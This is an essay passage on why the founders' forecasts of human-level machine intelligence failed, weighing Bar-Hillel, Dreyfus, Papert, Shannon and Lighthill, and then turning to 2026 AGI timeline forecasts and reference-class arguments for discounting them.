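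Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had organized the first conference on machine translation in 1952, saw his colleagues mistaking early progress for a nearly finished job. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), he considered a Russian sentence of 20 words, each with two possible English renderings, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible translations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 81 translations remain, so the program seems to have done nearly all the work. Bar-Hillel thought the last fifth of the job would take many times the effort of the rest and could never be fully completed. He called the mistake the "80 per cent fallacy", a name he had borrowed.

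Around 1970, Bar-Hillel told a meeting of the field's American interest group that AI researchers who get a computer to do something new tend to believe that only technical work remains. He argued that the step from not doing a task at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the talk in a 1972 book that he later reissued as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992). Mitchell credits Bar-Hillel with coining the term "first-step fallacy".

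Bar-Hillel accused researchers of underestimating how far they had to go. Dreyfus thought this was too generous, because he doubted that they were going in the right direction. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared their claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. A taller tree would bring the monkey closer, but no tree would get it there. If Bar-Hillel was right, the forecasters should have given later dates, but postponing the dates would not help if Dreyfus was right that they needed a different kind of program.

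Projecting from early results is sometimes reasonable. Armstrong and colleagues give Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as an example of a very successful forecast that doesn't depend on understanding the causes. People had measured the same quantity year after year, and the trend could have broken at any time but didn't. But Moore's law is a forecast about transistors, and extending it to intelligence takes a further argument.

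The founders of AI had no comparable series of measurements. They did have one relevant set of figures, the Logic Theorist's proof times, which rose sharply with each extra step. Extrapolating from those times would have made anyone less optimistic.

### Combinatorial explosion

Researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion from the start, but they wrongly assumed that the rules of thumb that controlled it on short problems would also control it on long ones.

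Suppose a problem offers ten options at each step and takes 20 steps to solve, which gives 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a million a second, far beyond the machines of 1960, would need about three million years. A good rule of thumb might leave only three options at each step, which cuts the number of sequences to about 3.5 billion. The same computer could check those in about an hour, which most researchers would have considered a triumph.

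| Steps | Options per step | Sequences | Time at a million a second | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years | 3,200 years |
| 20 | 3 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes | 3.5 seconds |
| 26 | 3 | 2.5 trillion | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 40 | 3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385,000 years | 385 years |

The same rule of thumb is useless at 40 steps. A program that can manage 20 steps has done only one part in 3.5 billion of the computing that 40 steps require, although it looks halfway there. Making the computer a thousand times as fast adds only about six steps to what it can do in an hour.

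Michie called the combinatorial explosion the AI researcher's "natural enemy" and thought almost the whole craft consisted of fighting it. His best example of how to overcome it is a puzzle of McCarthy's. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on an ordinary checkerboard after two squares at opposite corners are removed.

In one puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another soon has too many possibilities to check, and on a board of 80 by 80 squares it would be hopeless. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes can cover only 31 of each and cannot cover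 the board. This argument takes no longer for the larger board.

The checkerboard shows that the size of a search depends on both the problem and how someone has described it. The second description leaves almost nothing to search, but a person had to come up with it. Michie wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such descriptions for itself. The General Problem Solver could not invent them either.

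Programs could also avoid searching if people gave them enough knowledge of the subject. DENDRAL, a program from Stanford, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Michie reports that one kind of ether had 11,428,365 conceivable structures. DENDRAL's chemical theory and the data from a mass spectrometer cut these to 22,366, and a further measurement left one. By 1973 the program was better than postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of compounds. But people had written its knowledge into it, and that knowledge was of no use outside chemistry.

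### Knowledge of the world

Many researchers treated reasoning as the hard part of intelligence and facts as something to add later. This assumption first caused problems in machine translation.

Machine translation had started well. In 1954 a computer translated 60 Russian sentences before witnesses, in six or seven seconds each, according to Asia Times. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel recalled that the demonstration proved nothing to experts but turned the field into a contest for national prestige. He had been hopeful himself in the early 1950s, when people using a simple dictionary method by hand produced text that a specialist could understand with some effort.

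Bar-Hillel illustrated the problem with a short story about John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be something to write with or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking, because they know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start machine translation research, had suggested that a machine could choose the right meaning by looking at enough of the neighboring words. Bar-Hillel replied that neighboring words are enough only for intelligent readers. The story doesn't give the sizes of pens and boxes, so readers have to know them already.

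When Bar-Hillel told colleagues this, they usually asked why nobody could put the knowledge into the machine. He called the idea of such a "universal encyclopedia" for machines "utterly chimerical". Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make the right inference at the right moment.

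The verdict of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) led to the end of American funding for machine translation in 1966. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) judged the programs by their usefulness. In an earlier text on the committee's findings, Pierce (1965), the engineer who had expressed doubts about AI in 1961, defined machine translation as producing useful text without a human translator or editor. He wrote that nobody had done this for general scientific text, citing the Georgetown University project, which still needed human editors after eight years of work.

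Bar-Hillel used rough figures to show how poor machine translation could waste more time than it saved. A person might take two hours to translate a page that 100 scientists want to read. If a machine translation takes each of them 12 minutes to read instead of six, they lose ten hours in total to save the translator two. A faster computer would barely help, because the extra reading time comes from the poor quality of the text. Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the funding cuts lasted about twenty years and that the ALPAC report convinced other scientists that machine translation was hopeless.

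Terry Winograd of MIT gave the most famous example of the knowledge that programs lacked. In his example sentence, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. If the sentence ends "because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but if it ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" refers to the women. A translator into French has to decide which group is meant, because the French word for "they" would be different in each case. Grammar doesn't settle the choice, since both versions have the same structure. Michie pointed out that it depends on knowledge "reaching into almost every corner of social and political life".

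In the 1960s Ross Quillian, who worked under Simon, tried to give a program knowledge by entering the meanings of words by hand as a network of links. Dreyfus reports that the program held definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Quillian had hoped that it would soon learn new words from definitions in plain English, but after two years he concluded that this was much too difficult for the time. Minsky estimated that the program contained a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need a million. He also admitted that the programs in his 1968 collection, which included Quillian's, would "bog down inexorably as the information files grow".

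Suppose a program has to find two facts that together answer a question, and can test a million pairs a second. With 300 facts, there are about 45,000 pairs, which take less than a twentieth of a second to test. With a million facts, there are about 500 billion pairs, which take nearly six days. The program needs a way to select relevant facts before testing them. DENDRAL's knowledge narrowed the search by ruling out structures, but facts that don't narrow the search only add to it. Dreyfus asked whether Quillian's network would grow in proportion to the number of definitions or exponentially, and could find no answer in the published work.

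### What is hard for a machine

The forecasters also assumed that tasks that are hard for people are hard in themselves, so a machine that could do them could easily do the rest. Chess is the best example. In a 1983 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the first AI researchers were convinced that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellectual behavior. Feigenbaum and McCorduck mention the obvious objection that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unremarkable and many brilliant people play chess badly.

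Chess is also a poorer test of general intelligence for a computer than for a person. If a stranger plays well, we can safely assume that he can also follow a conversation, recognize his opponent and find his way home, because nearly everyone can do these things before learning chess. A program can become world champion without being able to do any of them.

Michie had run into this problem with robots at Edinburgh. He wrote that people can be amateurs at chess but not at moving about and handling things: "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks". We think the tasks are simple because nobody has told us that we are grandmasters. He compared the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back with a machine that could go to the tobacconist's shop and back. The trip to the shop is harder because the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the street wet, whereas a few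 equations describe everything that matters to the spacecraft's computer.

Even a very small world can be too complicated for a program that reasons by formal logic. Michie's colleague Robin Popplestone imagined a blind robot hand in a world with two places, "here" and "there", and three actions, which were go, pick up and let go. Everything at "here" is red, and the hand has to get something red to "there". The solution is to let go of whatever it is holding, go to "here", pick something up and go to "there". To deduce this, a program needs statements of what each action changes and of everything it leaves unchanged, including facts too obvious for even a child to mention, such as that letting go of one object doesn't move the others or change their color. Michie found that the need for such statements made automatic deduction intractable even in this toy problem.

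The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known account of the mistake in 1988. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox, and he explained it by evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for about a billion years. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reprints a longer extract, in which he calls abstract thought "a new trick" that is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because we are still bad at it.

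Knowing this would not have been enough to get the dates right, since Good's lizard argument of 1962 rested on much the same idea and he still guessed 1978. Even earlier, in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper from the late 1950s, McCarthy observed that researchers were programming computers to solve problems that demand high intelligence in people, while verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do remained out of reach. By contrast, Simon held, according to Mitchell, that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". That excluded recognition itself, which would have been the hard part for a machine in the 1960s.

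Moravec's paradox has exceptions, though, because what is hard for a machine depends on how people build it. Translation was one of the field's most expensive failures in 1966, but in 2021 Mitchell listed translating among hundreds of languages as something that had turned out to be relatively easy for computers. She listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges, and machines can now do that too. The paradox fits physical skills better than it fits language.

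### Memory and speed

The Dartmouth organizers had written that machine capacity was not the major obstacle. In 1961, Minsky would not quite rule out human-like intelligence on an IBM 704 with more memory, and he was willing to bet that the 704, properly programmed, could read print faster than a human. Pierce, a fellow panelist, asked how long he would have to wait.

Memory was too small. If a fact takes a sentence of 40 characters and each character takes six bits, the IBM 701's 73,728 bits could hold 307 facts, with no room for a program to use them. Minsky's million facts would have filled more than 3,000 such memories. By 1974 a computer common in AI laboratories had about 9.4 million bits, enough for about 39,000 facts. Magnetic tape held more but was much too slow for a program that had to consult its facts constantly.

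Minsky had allowed for a larger memory, but the 704 was far too slow by Moravec's later estimate of the brain's speed. In a 1998 essay, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec started from the retina, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job of detecting edges and motion. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. The JOHNNIAC, at 15,000 operations a second, was too slow by a factor of almost seven billion, and the 704 was not much better.

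This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina, and it might easily be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Even if the brain needs only a hundredth of Moravec's figure, the JOHNNIAC was tens of millions of times too slow. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung smartphone from 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Minsky could fairly have answered that a good program doesn't have to imitate the brain, just as an airplane doesn't flap its wings. But then the brain gives no reason to expect that the 704 would be enough, and no one ever wrote such a program.

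Later forecasters gave more weight to hardware. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolate the growth of computer power to the point where it matches an estimate of the brain's. This method avoids the first-step fallacy because it starts from a measured trend, but it assumes that suitable programs will exist by the time the hardware does.

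### Would faster computers have been enough?

Even with much more computing power, the methods of the 1960s would probably not have produced general intelligence. If a program follows three options at each step, a computer seven billion times as fast as the JOHNNIAC lets it search only about 21 steps further. The program would still lack everyday knowledge about councilmen, flattery and the size of a playpen.

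In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, argued in 1984 that these systems largely used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical only because computing was cheaper. One expert system configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. So cheaper computing made the old methods profitable but not general. Mitchell writes that expert systems often failed in new situations because the specialists who supplied the rules also relied on common sense without realizing it, and so never wrote it down.

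Because the rules of chess are complete, Deep Blue could make up for a lack of understanding by examining more positions. That approach doesn't work for applying a sick-leave policy, whose written rules don't cover every case.

Of the four causes, the lack of knowledge seems the most important for symbolic AI. It was largely responsible for the combinatorial explosion, since people avoid that problem by knowing what to ignore. Misjudging which tasks were hard did not stop any program from working, but it explains why researchers took so long to see how much knowledge was missing. The role of hardware is more complicated because it mattered most for a method that few of the leading forecasters used.

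The designer of a neural network sets up simulated neurons, shows the network examples, and lets a procedure adjust the strengths of the connections until the answers are good, so nobody has to write the rules. Dreyfus welcomed this approach in 1992 because it didn't require anyone to put common sense into words. But it requires a great deal of computing. A small modern language model, with a billion adjustable numbers, uses about two billion operations to produce a word. The JOHNNIAC would have needed 37 hours for each word and a month for a 20-word sentence. Training the model on 20 billion words would have taken it about 250 million years, and no computer-readable collection of text was that large.

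Even a researcher who had guessed the right approach in 1960 could not have shown that it worked. This partly excuses the founders for preferring symbolic methods, but not for their predicted dates, which didn't account for the decades of progress in chips and data that were still needed.

The success of learning from data has also undercut part of Bar-Hillel's argument. As late as 1995, a translation researcher gave a talk titled *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch, 1996). Bar-Hillel was right that the words around "pen" don't contain the knowledge needed to translate it. But he also claimed that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning, and today's systems do so routinely. They learned what they need to know about pens and boxes from billions of other sentences, without anyone compiling the encyclopedia.

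Dreyfus was partly right that early AI research was heading in the wrong direction. Present-day language models did not come from improving the Logic Theorist. But some early work, such as Samuel's checkers program, was heading in the right direction. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, combined look-ahead, learned scoring and practice against itself, as Samuel's program had, but on a vastly larger scale. The comparison of early AI to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is therefore unfair to Samuel's work.

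A claim dismissed as a first-step fallacy can still turn out to be right. In 2021 Mitchell gave the example of people calling GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, a "step toward general intelligence". Its successors write software and prove new theorems, so the description has held up quite well. An older example is the perceptron, a simple learning network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see and write. The perceptron was an ancestor of the networks that now do some of these things, but those networks took more than half a century to arrive, and nobody in 1958 had good evidence that the perceptron would lead to them.

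## Whether the failure could have been foreseen

The old forecasts look reckless today partly because we know that 1967 and 1980 passed without the machines Simon expected. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as inevitable and to believe that people at the time should have foreseen it. Armstrong and colleagues add that people also unknowingly revise their own memories and recall having been right. They recommend judging an old forecast only by the knowledge available at the time.

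A failure was foreseeable if the evidence of the time gave good reason to expect it, not just because somebody did expect it. Suppose nine out of ten bold promises about new technology miss their deadlines. Someone who dismisses all ten will be right nine times without knowing anything about technology. The critics' reasons are therefore better evidence of whether the failure was foreseeable than their conclusions are.

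If a careful outsider could have seen that the forecasts were weak, funders and journalists should have paid more attention to critics, and perhaps they should now. If nobody could have seen it, listening to critics would not have helped, and people could at most have been less certain.

### Shannon, Pierce and Taube

Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, so his doubts came from inside the field. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, he granted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, if the brain is a machine. But he added that the imitation might be very slow and would first require an exact description of the brain, which nobody could give. He also thought that brains and computers worked very differently. The brain kept working even when many of its parts failed, and a large fraction of its cells were active at once. A computer usually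 malfunctioned if one connection was wrong, and it did one small operation at a time.

Shannon suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which components would work in groups and no single component would have an easily described function. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent.

In 1963 Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The simulated networks had at most a few thousand cells, while he estimated that the brain had ten billion. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came, and gave no date. He also warned that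 prophets are often too conservative, because they predict faster trains and overlook the airplane.

Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, opened his lecture at the 1961 event by admitting that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because he was judging by machines and practices that were already becoming obsolete. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point. He later joked about the head of NASA, who had said on television that in the agency's step-by-step program "each step is based on the next." The joke also applies to forecasts that depend on discoveries nobody has made yet.

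The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI in the same year, with much weaker arguments. He thought machine intelligence was ruled out by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove. Muehlhauser objects that the human brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a similar argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas tacitly assumes that a real program would behave like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its axioms imply. Neither programs nor people can do that.

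Taube also argued that translation takes intuition and that computers can't have any, but he gave little reason for the second claim. He seemed to say that machines could not learn, and then admitted that some had learned to play games such as checkers. Muehlhauser gave up reading Taube after four chapters. Someone who read Taube first in 1961 could reasonably have concluded that the critics had no case.

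### What Dreyfus argued in 1965

Dreyfus made a much better case in a report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). He began with the field's record in games, problem solving and translation. In each, he found that researchers had succeeded early on easy tasks, made large claims, and then run into difficulties they had not expected.

In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak chess player on a six-by-six board. In 1965 Dreyfus judged that the only improvement since then was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for fully automatic high-quality translation "grim".

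Dreyfus's most useful example is a three-year forecast. In 1960 Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. By 1965 anyone could see that the field had missed this forecast, though its twenty-year forecasts had not yet come due.

Dreyfus then described three human abilities that he thought the programs lacked. He called the first *fringe consciousness*, which means taking account of many things without attending to any of them. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, and at one point he said, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended." People consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he could hardly have found the piece by checking every piece and its possible defenders in turn. Dreyfus thought the arrangement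 of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to it, and that only then did he start working through possible moves, which was all the programs could do.

The second ability is to tell what is essential from what is accidental. When Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a planning program for logic problems, they sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting took insight, and that people had supplied it before the program ran.

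The third is *ambiguity tolerance*. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a Los Alamos test, who might stand a mile away. People make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires, but Dreyfus believed a digital computer needs every term defined in advance.

He used betting on horses to argue that programmers could not simply add what was missing. A bettor can usually get by with the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But sometimes the race depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A program can never finish checking every fact that might matter, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

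Dreyfus did not claim that no machine could ever be intelligent. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations for its chemistry. He thought this was impossible in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He also conceded that only experiment could show how far faster machines and better rules of thumb would go. But he was inconsistent about how much he knew, writing that the limit of what digital computers could do "may be near" and, twenty pages later, that it "is near". He advised researchers to combine computers with people in the short run and to look to non-digital machines in the long run.

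### Papert's reply and the chess game

Papert answered Dreyfus in an MIT memo that he marked as a draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit to what digital computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what researchers had already achieved. Papert argued that knowing a limit exists is useless without knowing where it is, and that Dreyfus had located it only by assuming stagnation.

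Papert denied that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of early papers, so he had missed newer work. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment.

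Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about the sentence, but he had also used the programs' poor play as evidence that the limit was near, and within two years a program beat him. His defeat did not vindicate Simon's forecast, whose deadline passed that November with programs still far from winning the world championship.

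Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from those of the first decade or so, without asking whether a computer with a million times the capacity might do better. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had written, for example, that a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. With about seven legal moves a turn, that search would take some 2,500 years at a million sequences a second.

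Papert also found a mistake in Dreyfus's argument about language. Dreyfus had reasoned that each word's meaning depends on the context, and that the context depends on the meaning of each word. A computer would therefore have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this to two equations:

*x* + *y* = 101
*x* − *y* = 99

Each equation gives one unknown only if you already know the other, but together they give *x* = 100 and *y* = 1. So a computer need not get stuck in a circle when things depend on one another. This shows only that resolving ambiguity isn't impossible in the way Dreyfus thought, and Papert admitted that it was still a serious practical difficulty.

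Papert replied to the horse-race example that people overlook the goldenrod too. Dreyfus was comparing the machine with a human who never misses anything.

Papert was also angry that Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding his difficulties with chess. He pointed out that Newell and Simon's group had called the leading programs "mediocre" in a February 1963 paper that Dreyfus himself had quoted. Newell had also admitted in December 1962 that most of the problems of organizing such programs were at least partly unsolved. This is a good defense of their honesty, but it makes the forecasts harder to excuse, because anyone who doubted the forecasts could have found support in the forecasters' own papers.

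Papert thought that intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large. It might take one programmer a hundred years to write, or need a billion bits of memory. On this view, small experiments by one or two people proved very little, whether they failed or succeeded. But the successes of small programs were most of the evidence that Simon and Minsky had.

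### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill was also an outsider. He described *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (Lighthill, 1973) as an account of how the field appeared to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. He sorted the research into three categories. Category A was practical applications, and Category C was work connected with psychology and the study of the brain. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which mostly meant building robots.

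Lighthill approved of A and C but thought B had failed. According to the Wikipedia article *Lighthill report*, he found the attempt to build a robot with hand-eye coordination and common sense entirely disappointing, and thought chess programs were no better than human amateurs. He blamed the combinatorial explosion. He expected that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B.

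McCarthy objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. His main complaint was that Lighthill's three categories left out what most AI researchers thought they were doing, which was studying how problems relate to the methods that solve them, whether or not anyone applied the results or found the same methods in a brain. This criticism is fair, because dividing mathematics into engineering, physics and a bridge between the two would make pure mathematics look pointless in the same way.

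The two men disagreed about whether the work was worth continuing, not about how long it would take. McCarthy had already told Michie in 1972 that human-level programs might be five or five hundred years away, but a long wait doesn't settle whether the work is worth continuing.

Lighthill's survey is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the failure, because he wrote it after Simon's ten-year deadline had passed. Most of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll already expected human-level machine intelligence to take more than twenty years. Lighthill's own forecast did badly, since researchers were still building robots in 1998.

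### How much study it would have taken

Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them, though he might also have resisted as Pierce did. If he had spent more than 40 hours on it with a serious aim, such as advising a large funder, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He found Dreyfus's criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

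Armstrong and colleagues agree that Dreyfus was impressively right about the methods of his day, but they doubt that people had good reason to believe him. The Dartmouth organizers had built computers and programs, so they knew from experience what machines could do. Dreyfus had no training in the field and flatly contradicted those who did, and most outsiders who do that are wrong. He was clearly well informed and made many testable claims, but Armstrong and colleagues don't think this justified siding with him. They think the researchers of 1965 should at least have admitted that he might be right, and watched to see whether the next success would stall as well.

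These verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different ways of judging. Someone going by credentials would have had little reason to side with Dreyfus, but might have found his case convincing after spending a week reading the papers.

The comparison between Dreyfus and the Dartmouth group is also a little unfair to people who relied on experts. The Dartmouth proposal dates from 1955, ten years before Dreyfus wrote, and it gave no date for human-level machine intelligence. By the early 1960s, Shannon, who co-wrote the proposal, was saying that such machines were a long way off. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon probably had a stronger reputation then than Simon or Minsky. So even a reader who judged forecasters only by their reputation in the field had good reason to doubt a twenty-year forecast.

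Muehlhauser's estimate of 40 hours may be too low. He admits that he can't know how convincing Dreyfus would have seemed to someone who hadn't seen the next fifty years of AI, and that he might have ignored a philosopher or deferred to the experts. He also knew which critic to read, while a funder in 1965 might have spent those hours on Taube instead.

The failure became easier to foresee over time. When Simon spoke in 1957, there were very few programs to judge by, and a careful listener could have known only that nobody had good evidence for a date. By 1965 the slow progress in chess, Gelernter's missed forecast and the trouble with translation were all in print. Minsky therefore had less excuse in 1967 than Simon had ten years earlier, although he allowed more time.

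### Right about the dates, wrong about the limits

Saying that machines won't do something by 1980 is different from saying that digital computers will never do it. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said how far he thought digital computers could get in each.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Success | Success by 1965 |
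| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, easy proofs | Success | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, harder proofs | Only slight success | Machines beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and proved major new theorems in 2026 |
| Non-formal activities | Natural translation, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | No success | Machines translate well and hold conversations |

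Dreyfus was wrong about the last two areas, the ones that mattered for human-level machine intelligence. Muehlhauser reads him more charitably, taking "digital computer" to mean one running the symbolic programs of the time. This reading makes his claim about translation easier to defend, because today's systems learned to translate from examples, but it doesn't help with chess, where Deep Blue relied heavily on search. Dreyfus also wrote that significant developments in these two areas would need computers "of an entirely different sort", but today's neural networks run on digital chips.

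In a later essay with his brother Stuart, Hubert Dreyfus made a better distinction, between symbolic AI and neural networks that learn. Both kinds of program run on digital computers.

Shannon did better, partly because he said only that a new type of computer might be necessary. His description fits neural networks quite well, since the function of a single simulated neuron is seldom easy to describe. But researchers built these networks in software, on chips that are still digital. Pierce set no limit, so later progress could not prove him wrong.

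Papert was right that Dreyfus had mistaken the limits of small computers and early programs for the limits of all digital machines. But computers took nearly thirty more years to beat the world chess champion, and more than fifty to hold a good conversation. A funder who followed Dreyfus in 1965 would have been right to ignore Simon's deadlines, but might also have stopped paying for research on learning programs for digital computers, the kind that eventually worked.

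## The argument that past failure should discount present forecasts

In 2026 people who follow AI closely are again predicting machines that match or surpass the human mind, some within a year or two. The failure of Simon's forecasts is an obvious reason to be suspicious. A *discount* is a reduction in confidence in a present forecast because similar past forecasts failed. For example, someone who hears that such machines have an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030, but settles on 40 percent because the founders of AI were wrong, has applied a discount of half.

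### Forecasts in 2026

On November 13, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

Two weeks later Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put that chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the following year.

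Kokotajlo's colleagues had just moved to similar dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this as AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. That is narrower than human-level machine intelligence, though Kokotajlo expects other abilities to follow soon after. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

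A larger panel expects a much longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such forecasts, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and practiced forecasters. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the modern term for something close to human-level machine intelligence, was 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel answered in April and May, before the changes of mind that autumn.

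Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which ended its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report does grade its predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But without a definition, people could argue indefinitely about whether the AGI prediction came true.

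### Three premises

Some people argue that we should trust present forecasts of human-level machine intelligence less because earlier experts wrongly said it was near, and present forecasters are like them in the ways that matter. Muehlhauser had encountered this view by 2016. Mitchell made a related argument in 2021 when she compared claims about the language model GPT-3 with the first-step fallacy of the 1960s.

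The first premise is true of Simon, Minsky and Good but not of the whole field, since most of the computer scientists polled in 1972 expected human-level machine intelligence to take more than twenty years. Nobody disputes the second. The third is much harder to establish, because it depends on which *reference class* we choose, the group of past cases whose success rate we use to judge a new one.

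A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 can be grouped with other forecasts of human-level AI, forecasts by people close to the technology, forecasts about computers, or forecasts with a lead time of only four years. These groups have different records. Forecasts of the number of transistors on a chip were very accurate for decades, while no forecast of human-level AI has yet come true. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people who reason from past cases rarely justify how they group them beyond saying that the cases look alike, but also note evidence that the method improves accuracy in some fields.

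The most natural group to consider, all forecasts of human-level AI, can't contain a success until human-level AI exists. If it arrives in 2030, then on the day before, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, just as if it were still 200 years away. For the same reason, every known failure so far named a date that was too early. A forecast of 2100 would also be badly wrong if human-level AI arrived in 2030, but nobody can know that yet. The failed forecasts still count against the people who made them, because a good forecaster in 1960 would not have named 1980, but they can't show whether forecasters as a group tend to name dates that are too early.

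### The database of published forecasts

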